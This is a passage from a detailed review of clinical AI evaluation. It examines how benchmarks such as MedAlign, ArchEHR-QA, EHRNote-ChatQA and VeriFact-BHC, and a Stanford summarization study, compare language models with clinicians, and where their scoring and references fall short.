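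Every model lost those 9 points, so the error did not change the ranking. A ranking can therefore look sound even when the scores behind it are wrong. That might not matter to a hospital choosing the best model, but a hospital checking whether a model gives safe advice about chest pain would get the wrong answer. The errors also affected some models more than others. Adaptation raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score by 7.1 points and lowered that of the small open model Qwen3-8B by 2.1, so the plain translation had hidden part of the stronger model's lead.

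More than a third of the problems the Japanese physicians corrected during quality control had nothing to do with Japan and were already in HealthBench's original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medicine, apparently because several physicians had contributed without reconciling their criteria. HealthBench Professional's three stages of review should catch more of these errors, but nobody has checked its rubrics in the same way.

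Two Japanese physicians independently judged whether a response met a criterion, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. That is close to the agreement in the original HealthBench data, even though these physicians had just reviewed the criteria.

The chest-pain case may also help explain the specialists' low score on HealthBench Professional. The benchmark's contributors came from 50 countries, and according to OpenMFM, OpenAI matched physicians to cases by specialty. Unless OpenAI also matched them by country, some specialists probably lost points for advice that is correct where they practise.

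## MedAlign and ArchEHR-QA: clinicians' answers to questions about a patient's record

K-QA, the Med-PaLM studies and HealthBench Professional mostly test general medical knowledge. If two doctors disagree about an answer, the tests provide no way to settle who is right. But the answer to a question such as "Why did this patient need a second operation?" should be in the patient's record, so researchers can check both the model's answer and the clinician's reference answer against the notes. The model also has to find the right notes, however, and a fluent answer may be based on the wrong passage or on none.

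### MedAlign: what clinicians would ask an assistant to do

For *MedAlign*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked 15 clinicians at Stanford what they would want from an AI assistant with access to patients' records. The clinicians wrote their instructions in an online form without looking at any record, which protected patients' privacy and made clinicians easier to recruit. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 983 instructions. About 68% asked the assistant to find and summarise information, such as the patient's last annual check-up. Only 17% resembled the questions in licensing exams.

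The team then had to find a suitable patient for each instruction. For each of the 407 instructions that applied to patients in general, a keyword search picked five candidate records, which the researchers checked by hand. The search's first choice was suitable for 59% of the instructions, compared with 38% for a record picked at random. At least one of the five was suitable for 303 instructions (74%). For each of these 303, another clinician, from the same specialty where possible, read the record and wrote a short response as if the request had come on the date of the last entry.

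Nine clinicians with access to the complete record judged responses from six systems without knowing which system wrote each one. A response counted as incorrect if it was clinically inappropriate given the record, contained an error that would change the clinical interpretation, or did not address the instruction. The table gives input limits in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes, and 2,048 tokens are roughly 1,500 English words.

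| System | Input limit in tokens | Responses judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading the whole record in portions | 32,768 per portion | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 | 32,768 | 39.9% |
| GPT-4, restricted | 2,048 | 48.2% |
| Vicuña-13B | 2,048 | 65.0% |
| Vicuña-7B | 2,048 | 66.7% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 2,048 | 68.3% |

These error rates are for models from 2023. Fleming and colleagues did not count hallucinations separately, so the table doesn't show how many incorrect responses contained invented facts and how many left something out or did not answer the question asked.

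### What happens when the record is too long

None of the records fitted into 2,048 tokens, and only 19.6% fitted into GPT-4's full 32,768. The team removed the earliest entries from records that were too long, so the models saw the most recent ones. Two rows of the table differ only in how much of the record GPT-4 received, and the longer input raised the number of correct responses by about 25 out of 303.

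Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient has ever reacted badly to the dye used in scans, and the only reaction was eight years ago. A model given only the last year of notes may reply that the record mentions no reaction. That matches the notes the model received, but the full record does mention one, and the doctor can't tell from the reply that most of the record was missing.

Perhaps surprisingly, GPT-4 still got more than half the responses right from only about 1,500 words of a record. Clinicians may mostly ask about recent events, and recent notes often repeat the older history. The version that read the whole record in portions drafted a response from the oldest portion and revised it after each later one. It made the fewest errors, though clinicians ranked its responses very slightly below those of GPT-4 with a single long input.

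Newer models accept much more text, but they don't necessarily use it well. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) gave models either a patient's whole set of notes, up to about 131,000 tokens, or only the passages a search had picked out. Models answered better overall with the selected passages, but worse on questions that required reasoning about changes over time, probably because a search finds the passages that best match the question and misses the steps between them. The study used open models from the Qwen2.5 family, so the trade-off may be different for the strongest current models.

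### Automatic scores and clinicians' rankings

Fleming and colleagues used the 303 written responses as references for automatic scores, then compared those scores with the clinicians' rankings of the six systems. Kendall's tau, the measure of similarity between rankings also used in the Japanese study, was 0.37 for COMET (a score developed for machine translation), 0.34 for BERTScore and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Between clinicians it was 0.44. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.37 means that two rankings put (1 + 0.37) / 2 = 68.5% of pairs in the same order. The equivalent figure between clinicians is 72%, and random ordering would average 50%.

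COMET therefore looks almost as good as a second clinician, but mainly because the clinicians agreed so little. It ranked GPT-4 above Vicuña and Vicuña above MPT, as the clinicians did, but did not reliably reproduce their ranking of the three versions of GPT-4, so a researcher who relied on it could have missed the effect of cutting the record. UniEval's consistency score, which is meant to detect conflicts between a text and its source, did far worse, with a tau of 0.09.

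### ArchEHR-QA: marking the sentences that matter

Unlike MedAlign's written responses, the answers in ArchEHR-QA, a dataset from the US National Library of Medicine, indicate which parts of the record they came from. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes 134 cases, each combining a question from a public forum about health with a discharge summary from MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. The question and the summary come from different patients, because no public dataset contained patients' questions together with their own records. The researchers looked for summaries that matched the story in the forum post and made small changes to the post where necessary, such as replacing "mother" with "father".

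Each case has four parts:

- the patient's question, with an average length of 91 words
- a clinician's rewording of it in about ten words, such as "Why did they perform the emergency salvage repair on him?"
- an excerpt from the discharge summary, in which annotators labelled every sentence *essential* (the answer must use it), *supplementary* (it gives support but isn't necessary) or *not relevant*
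- an answer of about 75 words by a clinician, with the numbers of the supporting sentences

The average ArchEHR-QA excerpt has 26 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. The researchers had already removed paragraphs that contained nothing relevant, so finding the evidence is much easier than in MedAlign's complete records.

Which sentences are essential is partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who reviewed the researchers' first labels changed 797 of 3,450, and Demner-Fushman, a physician, then changed 576 of the clinicians' labels. The most common change in both rounds was from essential to supplementary. The reviewers could see the existing labels, so independent labellers would probably have disagreed more.

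These numbers give a rough idea of how well a clinician would do on the test. About 887 sentences are essential in the final version, and Demner-Fushman had downgraded 323 others from essential to supplementary. Even if the clinicians had found all 887, their labels would have had an F1 of 2 × 887 / (887 + 323 + 887), or 85%, against the final ones, so their actual F1 must be 85% or lower. A system that scores 100% would therefore match one reviewer's decisions more closely than other clinicians did.

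### A readable answer with the wrong citations

ArchEHR-QA scores evidence and wording separately. The evidence score is the F1 of the sentences an answer cites. The *strict* version counts only essential sentences as correct, so citing a supplementary sentence lowers precision even though the rules allow it. The *lenient* version also counts supplementary sentences as correct. The answer score averages six measures of similarity to the clinician's answer, including ROUGE, BERTScore and a comparison of medical terms. In 2025 the overall score was the mean of the strict evidence score and the answer score.

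In *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025) give the example of a patient whose bile duct was blocked by stones and sludge. The patient was taking Udiliv, a drug that can dissolve some gallstones. The question is whether medication could have flushed out the sludge or whether ERCP, a procedure in which doctors reach the duct with a tube through the mouth, was the only cure.

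| Sentence | What it reports | Label | Clinician's answer | Sample system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctors placed a stent to drain the blocked duct | Essential | Cited | Cited |
| 2 | Poor blood clotting prevented them from removing stones | Supplementary | | |
| 3 | They found pus and advised at least a week of Zosyn, an antibiotic | Not relevant | | Cited |
| 4 | They stopped another antibiotic | Not relevant | | |
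| 5 | Worsening liver tests led to a second ERCP | Essential | Cited | |
| 6 | Sludge and stones had blocked the stent | Essential | Cited | |
| 7 | Doctors removed the stones and the stent | Essential | Cited | Cited |
| 8 | A final X-ray of the ducts was clear | Supplementary | | Cited |

The system's answer reads well and explains that medication alone may not clear the blockage, that ERCP allowed doctors to place a stent and remove stones, and that Zosyn helped with the infection but could not flush out the sludge. It cites sentence 3 for the last point, but that sentence reports a course of antibiotics and doesn't mention drugs failing to clear a duct. The answer also omits the blocked stent and the worsening liver tests, which explain why the patient needed a second procedure.

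The answer cites four sentences, two of which are essential, and misses two other essential sentences. Strict precision and recall are therefore both 2/4, and F1 is 50%. Lenient precision is 3/4 and lenient recall is 3/6, so lenient F1 is 60%.

Averaging the two scores can hide serious failures. Suppose a system reproduced the clinician's answer word for word but cited sentences 2, 3, 4 and 8. It would score close to 100 for the answer and 0 for the evidence. The average, about 50, is higher than the winning system's overall score in 2025. A system that cited sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 but wrote that tablets had dissolved the stones would get full marks for evidence. Soni and Demner-Fushman found milder cases of this error in real output, where a model cited relevant sentences but misreported their content.

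A correct citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited sentence. The best prompting method that Soni and Demner-Fushman tried had the model write its answer first and then look for supporting sentences. A doctor can still use these citations to check the answer, but the model may have written it from general medical knowledge.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Twenty-nine teams entered the 2025 competition. The winning team, LAMAR, scored 58.8% for evidence, 35.0% for the answer and 46.9% overall. The organisers' baseline, an unmodified Llama 3.3 with a basic prompt, scored 43.7%, 32.6% and 38.1% respectively. LAMAR's lead came mostly from choosing better evidence. Its answers were either hardly better than the baseline's or better in ways that the six similarity measures did not detect.

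LAMAR came first only in the final scoring. During the competition, the organisers used provisional labels and compared the answers with the essential note sentences and the questions. DMIS Lab led then with 53.7% overall, but it fell to 19th place with 34.1% when the organisers used the final labels and the clinicians' answers as references. Its evidence score dropped from 58.6% to 52.8% and its answer score from 48.8% to 15.4%, so the change of reference caused most of the drop in its overall score.

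Copying from the notes is probably the best way to score well when the notes are the reference. Soni and Demner-Fushman also tested a simple program that copied sentences from the notes. It scored 45.0% against the notes, higher than every language model they tried, but 30.3% against the clinicians' answers, which put it near the bottom. The marked sentences therefore can't replace written answers as a reference, because comparing a system's output with them doesn't test whether it has turned the notes into a reply to the question.

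The 2026 edition has four separate tasks and, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), 167 cases. The table gives the best scores, as reported by Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Their own system came first at choosing evidence.

| Task | Test cases | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the patient's question in at most 15 words | 47 | Similarity to the clinician's version | 31.2 |
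| Choose the smallest set of sentences needed for an answer | 47 | Strict F1 | 63.7 |
| Write an answer of at most 75 words | 47 | Similarity to the clinician's answer | 36.3 |
| Link each sentence of the clinician's answer to its evidence | 147 | F1 | 81.5 |

The 36.3 for written answers is a similarity score, not the percentage of answers that were correct. The best evidence score was five points higher than in 2025, but the test cases were new and choosing evidence had become a separate task, so the increase may not reflect progress. Majeedi and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and stronger models might do better.

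In the linking task, a system is given a finished answer and only has to find where each part came from. To choose evidence, it must also judge what the patient needs to know, and even the annotators often disagreed about that. This may explain much of the gap between 81.5 and 63.7, although the two tasks used different sets of cases.

The team WisPerMed came first at writing answers but 12th at choosing evidence. Another team came 13th at writing answers and fourth at choosing evidence. It would have been hard to tell from the scores for written answers alone which systems could find the right sentences.

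### Conversations that cover several admissions

A doctor reading an old record usually has more than one question and may have to consult summaries from several hospital stays. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from the discharge summaries of 967 patients in MIMIC-IV, with one to five summaries per patient. It contains 8,036 questions about the patients' care, each followed by a second question about which sections of which summaries support the answer.

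Clinicians contributed less to this text than to MedAlign or ArchEHR-QA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and five answer options for each, using templates developed with medical experts. Eleven physicians and a nurse then reviewed everything, with one reviewer per conversation. They corrected 1.3% of the answers marked correct for questions about care and 5.3% for questions about sources.

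| Model | Right about care | Right about the source | Right about both | Whole conversation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.9% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 95.9% | 79.0% | 76.5% | 17.4% |

Across the study's 24 models, accuracy averaged 22 percentage points lower on the question about sources than on the question about care. Without the question about sources, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash would have looked almost perfect and almost equal. Gemini's lead on sources may be real, but a model from the same family wrote the options, and the reviewers' corrections suggest that the right source was harder to identify than the right answer. Discharge summaries often repeat information, so more than one section can support the same statement.

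The models' scores are much lower for whole conversations than for single pairs of questions, mostly because an average conversation has 8.3 pairs and the model must get all of them right. If Gemini 3 Flash got each pair right 91.7% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 0.917^8.3 = 49% of conversations without a mistake. It completed 52%. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 33%, and it completed 38%. The lower scores still matter to a doctor who needs every answer to be right, but they aren't evidence that one mistake causes the next.

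Kim and colleagues conclude from separate evidence that errors carry over from one turn to the next. Averaged over the models, accuracy on questions about care was 83.3% after a correct answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. The test's writers had tried to cause such errors by including wrong options that fitted earlier mistakes. However, some records are more confusing than others, and a confusing record would produce several errors in the same conversation even if none caused another. Replacing a model's wrong answer with the right one and continuing the conversation would distinguish between the two explanations.

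More admissions also made the task harder. Average accuracy was 8.9 points lower for care and 5.5 points lower for sources in patients with five summaries than in patients with one.

### Errors in the notes and questions without an answer

Marking the evidence lets graders give a model credit for finding the right facts, however it words them. It also exposes correct answers that have no documented basis. But the labels record only whether a sentence is relevant, so a model's evidence score rises even if the sentence it repeats and cites gives the wrong dose, or was copied by a doctor from an earlier note and is no longer true. Detecting such mistakes would require comparing the note with other documents or asking the people who treated the patient.

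The clinicians' own text also contains mistakes. In the bile duct case, the patient is "her" in the note but "him" in the clinician's version of the question. In another case, about a ruptured aorta, the clinician argues that surgery was necessary because the patient's heart stopped twice during the operation. The cited sentence does report two cardiac arrests, but they happened after the surgeons had started, so they can't have been the reason for operating.

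Two of the five sentences in that answer have no citation. One explains that a patient with such a rupture will die without immediate repair, which is general medical knowledge and useful to a family that wants to know why doctors operated. The competition rules in BioNLP's *ArchEHR-QA 2025* let the organisers ignore unsupported sentences when scoring an answer. A false general claim without a citation would therefore not change the evidence score and might lower the similarity score only slightly.

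The rules also allow for notes that may not fully answer a question, as in the bile duct case. The excerpt doesn't mention Udiliv or whether medication could have worked. The clinician's answer describes the procedures accurately but doesn't mention medication, so it leaves the patient's main question open. A reply would arguably be more honest if it began by saying that the notes don't explain why doctors chose ERCP over medication, but the reference contains no such statement, so adding one would probably lower the similarity score.

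None of these tests measures how well a model recognises that a record contains no answer. Soni and Demner-Fushman selected summaries that could serve as evidence for the question. MedAlign left out the general instructions for which the search found no suitable patient, and AlMannaa and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from one of their datasets, though nobody removes such questions in advance in a hospital. Researchers could test this ability by deleting the essential sentences from some ArchEHR-QA cases and counting how often a model still answers confidently.

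## Radiology reports and progress notes: the 2024 study in which models matched clinicians

Someone who summarises a document has no question to answer and must decide what matters to the reader. The best-known comparison of models and clinicians on this task is a Stanford study by Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2024. Physicians rated GPT-4's summaries as equal to clinicians' in 45% of comparisons and better in 36%. The study used clinicians' text in all three possible ways: models learned from it, automatic measures used it as the reference, and physicians compared it with the best model's output.

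### Four tasks and the people behind the references

A radiology report has a *findings* section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and an *impression*, which gives the main points to the doctor who ordered the scan. The study's first task is to write the impression from the findings. The other three are to shorten a patient's question, list a hospital patient's problems from a progress note, and write an assessment and plan from a conversation between doctor and patient.

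| Data | Samples | Average tokens, input and reference | Origin of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-i, chest X-rays from Indiana | 3,400 | 52 and 14 | Physicians' impressions from routine care |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays from Beth Israel | 128,000 | 75 and 22 | Physicians' impressions from routine care |
| MIMIC-III, CT and MRI scans | 67,000 | 160 and 61 | Physicians' impressions from routine care |
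| MeQSum, patients' questions | 1,200 | 83 and 14 | Short questions that three medical experts wrote for research |
| ProbSum, progress notes from MIMIC-III | 755 | 1,013 and 23 | Phrases from the treating clinicians' plans, which medical students picked out |
| ACI-Bench, conversations | 126 | 1,512 and 211 | A language model's drafts, which scribes and physicians corrected |

Only MeQSum's experts tried to write the best summary of the text they were given. A radiologist has seen the images and often earlier scans, and may write in the impression that nothing has changed since the last scan without having mentioned that scan in the findings. A model can't get this information from the findings alone.

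### How medical students made the problem lists

Medical schools teach doctors to write progress notes in four parts. *Subjective* covers symptoms and recent events, *Objective* covers examinations and test results, *Assessment* describes the patient's overall condition, and *Plan* sets out the treatment for each problem. *BioNLP Workshop 2023 Shared Task 1A* (Gao, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of ProbSum that researchers released for a 2023 competition. In this version, models receive the first three parts and have to list the problems named in the fourth.

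The lists date from a year earlier. *Hierarchical Annotation for Building A Suite of Clinical Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2022) describes how two medical students marked the words in each Plan that named a problem and separated them from the treatment. A critical care physician had trained them for three weeks and checked their work at intervals. The students also labelled how each part of the Plan related to the rest of the note. The examples in the table are invented and concern a patient with pneumonia.

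| Label | Meaning | Example | Parts of plans | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The main problem | Pneumonia | 1,404 | Yes |
| Indirect | A complication, or another problem linked to the rest of the note | Kidney injury from the infection | 1,599 | Yes |
| Neither | A problem without such a link | Gout | 1,913 | No |
| Not relevant | No problem at all | Nutrition | 1,018 | No |

The reference lists leave out the problems that students labeled "Neither" because, as Gao, Caskey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tasks 1 and 3 from Progress Note Understanding Suite of Tasks*, nobody could discover them from the rest of the note. Leaving them out makes the test fairer to models, but it also removes 39% of the parts of plans that dealt with a problem, so the reference lists are much shorter than the lists of problems the doctors were treating.

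Van Veen and colleagues describe the lists as the work of "attending medical experts". The words come from clinicians, but no clinician wrote these lists as summaries. The annotation rules also removed detail, reducing a heart attack with a named artery and a procedure to "myocardial infarction". When a model lists a problem missing from the reference, the treating doctor may well have written it down.

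The students' agreement on the relation labels was good, with a kappa of 0.74, although the check covered only ten notes. Their most common disagreement, affecting almost 10% of all labels, was whether a problem was Indirect or Neither, which determines whether the problem enters the reference. The team also discarded 741 notes, or 49% of those reviewed, because their plans were organized by organ system ("Renal", "Cardiovascular") without naming a problem. ProbSum therefore provides little evidence about patients whose doctors write notes that way.

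Some entries require a diagnosis as well as a summary. In one example, the Assessment mentions a heart attack and the reference contains "multivessel CAD" (disease in several of the heart's arteries). *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* therefore treats ProbSum as a test of predicting what the doctor wrote in the Plan.

### Examples in the prompt and light fine-tuning

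Van Veen and colleagues adapted general models to these tasks in two ways. The first was to put sample summaries in the prompt. For each new text, software searched the training data for the most similar texts and placed them, with their clinicians' summaries, before the new one. The number of examples started at one and doubled repeatedly, up to the model's input limit. The researchers instructed the model to use the examples to guide its choice of words. A normal chest X-ray report closely resembles many of the thousands of others, so in simple cases the examples may almost contain the answer.

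The second way was QLoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that stores the model in compressed form and leaves its existing weights unchanged. It gives some of the model's large tables of numbers two thin tables each, trains only the thin tables, and adds their product to the large one. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many, and their product has the same shape as the large table. Training adjusts the thin tables to bring the model's output closer to the clinicians' summaries.

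Even one example in the prompt considerably improved the automatic scores in almost all cases. Med-Alpaca, a version of the open model Alpaca with further training on medical questions and answers, summarised worse than Alpaca itself. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. On the Indiana X-rays, GPT-3.5 had a ROUGE-L of 34.3 with no assigned role, 35.5 as a medical professional and 27.8 as a wizard in Middle Earth.

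GPT-4 with as many examples as would fit in its prompt did best overall of the eight models, so the team chose it for the comparison with clinicians. They could not fine-tune it because OpenAI keeps its weights private. The physicians therefore compared clinicians' summaries only with those from GPT-4 with examples, and their verdict doesn't cover models fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries.

### Ten physicians compare the summaries

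Five radiologists judged the radiology impressions, and five hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) judged the short questions and problem lists. The team left out the conversations because they were too long for the physicians to read. For each of the three remaining tasks, all five physicians compared the same 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which was the model's. They used a five-point scale to record which summary was better on completeness, correctness and conciseness. They made 1,500 judgments on each measure, or 4,500 in all.

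The clinicians' summaries were preferred in 19% of cases and GPT-4's in 36%. The table gives the average preference on a scale from −10 to 10. Positive numbers favour the model, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology impressions | 2.8* | 1.7* | 0.0 |
| Patients' questions | 1.6* | 0.6* | 0.6* |
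| Problem lists | 2.6* | 0.4 | 0.6* |
| All three | 2.3* | 0.8* | 0.4* |

GPT-4's lead was mostly in completeness. Its lead in correctness was small, averaging 0.8 points. If a slight preference counts as 5 points, 100 comparisons would give that average when the model received 16 more slight preferences than the clinicians and the rest were ties.

GPT-4's summaries, unlike Med-PaLM 2's answers, were about as long as the clinicians' on average, and Van Veen and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain why the model's were rated more complete. The problem lists also had similar average lengths (29 and 27 tokens), but the clinicians' lists varied in length almost twice as much as those from GPT-4, which was prompted to list three to seven problems. Some of the clinicians' lists were probably very short, and those would have been rated less complete.

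Individual physicians were not very consistent with one another. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.77, but they describe the average of five readers, which is more reliable than any single reader. A value of R for five readers corresponds to R / (5 − 4R) for one, so 0.77 becomes 0.40 and 0.21 becomes 0.05. One hospitalist called all 100 pairs of questions a tie on both correctness and conciseness. Those 200 verdicts are about a tenth of all the ties, if the 45% covers all three measures.

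All ten physicians were also authors of the paper. They didn't know whether a human or a model had written each summary, and the team standardised capitals and punctuation so that these wouldn't give it away. But some impressions recommended further tests or referred to earlier scans, and the radiologists reviewing them were told to ignore such phrases. A remark about an earlier scan is a strong hint that a human wrote the impression. It may also be the part most useful to the doctor who ordered the scan, so ignoring it probably denied the radiologists who wrote the impressions some credit.

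### Errors and possible harm

Van Veen and colleagues also counted three kinds of fabricated information.

| Share of samples with the error | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changing a fact so that it is wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Adding information that the reader cannot infer from the input (hallucination) | 5% | 12% |

The last row counts statements that the input doesn't support, but the clinicians could also draw on the images, the patient and the rest of the record. In one case, a physician saw a urinary tract infection in a problem list, found no support for it in the note and assumed that the model had invented it, but clinicians had written that list. The paper concludes that medical experts can hallucinate too, but the treating doctor may have seen a test result that isn't in the note.

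Some of the model's statements were false. It listed eosinophilia, an excess of one type of white blood cell, for a patient whose note recorded those cells at 0.0%. In another case, a patient had asked about "diabetes and neuropathy". GPT-4 kept the phrase, whereas the expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", which assumes that the diabetes caused the nerve damage. Readers liked the model's literalness only in some cases.

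The radiologists' typical error was to confuse left and right. A reader can easily spot a mismatch by comparing the impression with the findings, and a model that copies the side from the findings will avoid one. But the reader needs the images to tell which section is correct. If the radiologist dictated the wrong side in the findings and the correct side in the impression, the model's summary would match the findings and repeat the error.

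To estimate harm, the team took 27 radiology pairs and 44 progress-note pairs in which physicians had found one summary more complete or correct. Reviewers judged how likely and how severe any harm would be if a hospital used the worse summary instead of the better one. The paper reports the likelihood of harm as 14% for the clinicians' summaries and 12% for GPT-4's, and the extent of harm as 22% and 16%. These figures are hard to interpret exactly because the paper describes them as percentages of all samples, but the two extent figures add up to 38%, and the 71 pairs are only 36% of the 200 in these two tasks.

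The harm results are also less favourable to GPT-4 than they look. Physicians preferred its summaries almost twice as often as the clinicians'. If the same was true of these 71 pairs, the model's summary was the worse one in far fewer of them, yet the likelihood of harm was nearly the same for both. A bad summary from the model would then have been more dangerous, on average, than a bad one from a clinician.

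### Automatic scores and the physicians' judgments

The study also tested how well four automatic measures correlated with the physicians' judgments: BLEU, which counts shared sequences of one to four words, MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in the two texts, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. All the correlations were weak, around 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated best with completeness, while BERTScore and MEDCON correlated best with correctness. BLEU had the weakest correlation with conciseness, presumably because a longer text has more words that can match.

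Even these weak correlations don't show which summary was better. Van Veen and colleagues correlated the scores with the size of the physicians' preference, not its direction, because the automatic measures show only how similar two summaries are. Suppose the radiologist's impression gives the wrong side of the body and the model's gives the correct one, and in a second report the reverse is true. Both pairs differ by one word, so they get about the same score, although the model's summary is better only in the first.

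The problem lists show how misleading ROUGE-L can be. In *CUED at ProbSum 2023*, Manakul, Fathullah and colleagues (2023) combined several fine-tuned versions of Clinical-T5, a small medical model, and won the competition with a ROUGE-L of 32.8. Van Veen and colleagues list the same system at 30.1 and GPT-4 at 27.2. GPT-4 scored lower, yet physicians found its lists more complete than the reference lists. The physicians were not asked to compare the two systems, so either could be better.

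### How a model can beat the summaries it learned from

One way a model could surpass the text it learned from is by averaging out individual slips. Suppose radiologists confuse left and right in 3% of impressions, at random. Nothing in the findings predicts which reports contain the slip, so a model trained on them would learn to give the correct side a probability of 97% and the wrong side 3%. If it picked words in those proportions, it would make the mistake as often as the radiologists did.

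But models don't have to pick words in those proportions. A setting called *temperature* raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Van Veen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which reduces the odds of the wrong side from 0.03/0.97 to (0.03/0.97)^10, or less than one in a trillion. In this idealised case, a model that learned from radiologists who sometimes name the wrong side would almost never do so itself.

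The same arithmetic makes shared bad habits more common. If 60% of radiologists leave out a certain kind of minor finding, the odds of including it fall from 0.4/0.6 to (0.4/0.6)^10, or about 0.017, and the model leaves it out 98% of the time. The model would also exaggerate the habit of adding unsupported statements in situations where most doctors add them.

This explanation fits fine-tuned models best. GPT-4's weights did not change, and its examples, like those in the K-QA prompt, probably showed it more about the expected format than about medicine. One faulty example among many would have had little influence. GPT-4 could do better than the clinicians' summaries because they were never its main source of skill.

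Unlike a model, a radiologist with a long list of scans may also put less effort into the last report of the day than into the first. Van Veen and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. Part of GPT-4's advantage could also have come from the rules of the comparison, which counted clinicians' outside knowledge as fabrication or required readers to ignore it.

### Whether the model outperformed medical experts

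The study supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. When GPT-4 summarised short texts, physicians liked its summaries at least as much as clinicians' routine writing, or phrases that students had extracted from that writing. Few of the clinicians were trying to write the best summary they could, and those treating patients did not know that anyone would grade their work. The headache specialists in the study by Lozano and colleagues knew that their summaries would be graded, and graders chose them as favourites more often than any model's.

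Unlike the other datasets, MeQSum uses summaries that experts wrote for research and another doctor checked. Physicians still preferred GPT-4's questions to the experts' on all three measures, though by small margins. This result is the best support for the title's claim, but condensing a message into 15 words is a weak test of medical expertise.

There is a good argument for comparing models with the impressions radiologists write routinely, because those are what a hospital would replace, provided that the comparison gives credit for everything a radiologist contributes. A fairer test of skill would add a third set of impressions, written from the findings alone by radiologists who know that colleagues will compare their work with a model's.

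Bednarczyk and colleagues open their review by questioning the title's claim. They doubt that hospitals need software to write impressions at all, and point out that a summary's purpose depends on who will read it. They also cite a recommendation to evaluate at least 130 documents when testing tools that support clinical decisions. Van Veen's study used 100 per task, but it was still more careful than most. It was the only one of the 30 studies in the review to analyse risks to patients, and most of the others with human graders used 50 documents or fewer.

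Later work has confirmed the result mainly for other limited tasks. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* bases its conclusion on summaries of a published consensus statement on knee rehabilitation, not of patient records. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, acknowledges that models match experts on specific tasks but cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Because the rates vary so widely, a low rate on one task is little reason to expect a low rate on another.

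The longest texts in the physicians' comparison were progress notes of roughly 750 words, and Van Veen and colleagues warn against extending the result to longer or multiple documents. The evidence on longer records is less encouraging. In a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues, cited in *Shimo Lab at "Discharge Me!"* (2024), only 33% of the discharge summaries that GPT-4 wrote from patients' records were free of errors. There is no matching figure for clinicians, so this result doesn't show that doctors would have done better. Direct comparisons are scarce because few researchers had attempted the task. In Bednarczyk's review, only one of the 30 studies specified that its model summarised several related documents together.

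## MIMIC-III hospital courses: checking clinicians' and models' summaries against the record

The longest texts that physicians compared in Van Veen's study were single progress notes. A brief hospital course condenses dozens of notes by different people, and checking it is slow because the evidence for any sentence could be in any of those notes. VeriFact-BHC pairs clinicians' routine hospital courses for 100 MIMIC-III patients with ones written by Llama 3.1 70B. Other clinicians checked every statement against the notes, and the dataset includes their verdicts.

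*VeriFact*, a preprint by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), described the dataset and an automatic checker, also called VeriFact. *NEJM AI* published the final study in December 2025. The dataset has 13,290 statements in the preprint but 13,070 in the version that Chung and colleagues released in August 2026 to match the final study. The newer release omits exact repeats within a document, which may explain the difference.

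### Two accounts of the same hospital stay

The team picked patients at random from those with at least ten notes in their record and at least two physicians' notes, besides the discharge summary, from their last admission. These patients are therefore better documented than most in MIMIC-III. The median patient had 22 notes from the admission, or roughly 8,000 words at about 375 words per note.

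Llama 3.1 summarised each note in at most four sentences, drafted a hospital course from the earliest summaries, and revised the draft as it worked through the later ones. It shortened any draft that grew beyond 1,000 tokens. This method works for a record of any length, but a long physician's note has the same four-sentence limit as a brief nursing entry. The researchers made little effort to improve the summaries because they mainly wanted to study how to check them, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models write hospital courses.

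Software then split each text into sentences, and Llama 3.1 separately rewrote each text as single claims, such as "The patient presented with nausea." Three clinicians labelled every statement using all of the patient's notes except the final discharge summary:

- *Supported* means that the notes fully back the statement.
- *Not Supported* means that the notes contradict the statement or back only part of it.
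- *Not Addressed* means that the notes do not mention it.

The Not Supported label covers both claims that the notes contradict and claims that include something the notes never mention, so readers can't count contradictions from the labels alone. If the notes record that a patient took aspirin but never mention metoprolol, "He took aspirin and metoprolol" is Not Supported, and so is "He has never taken aspirin".

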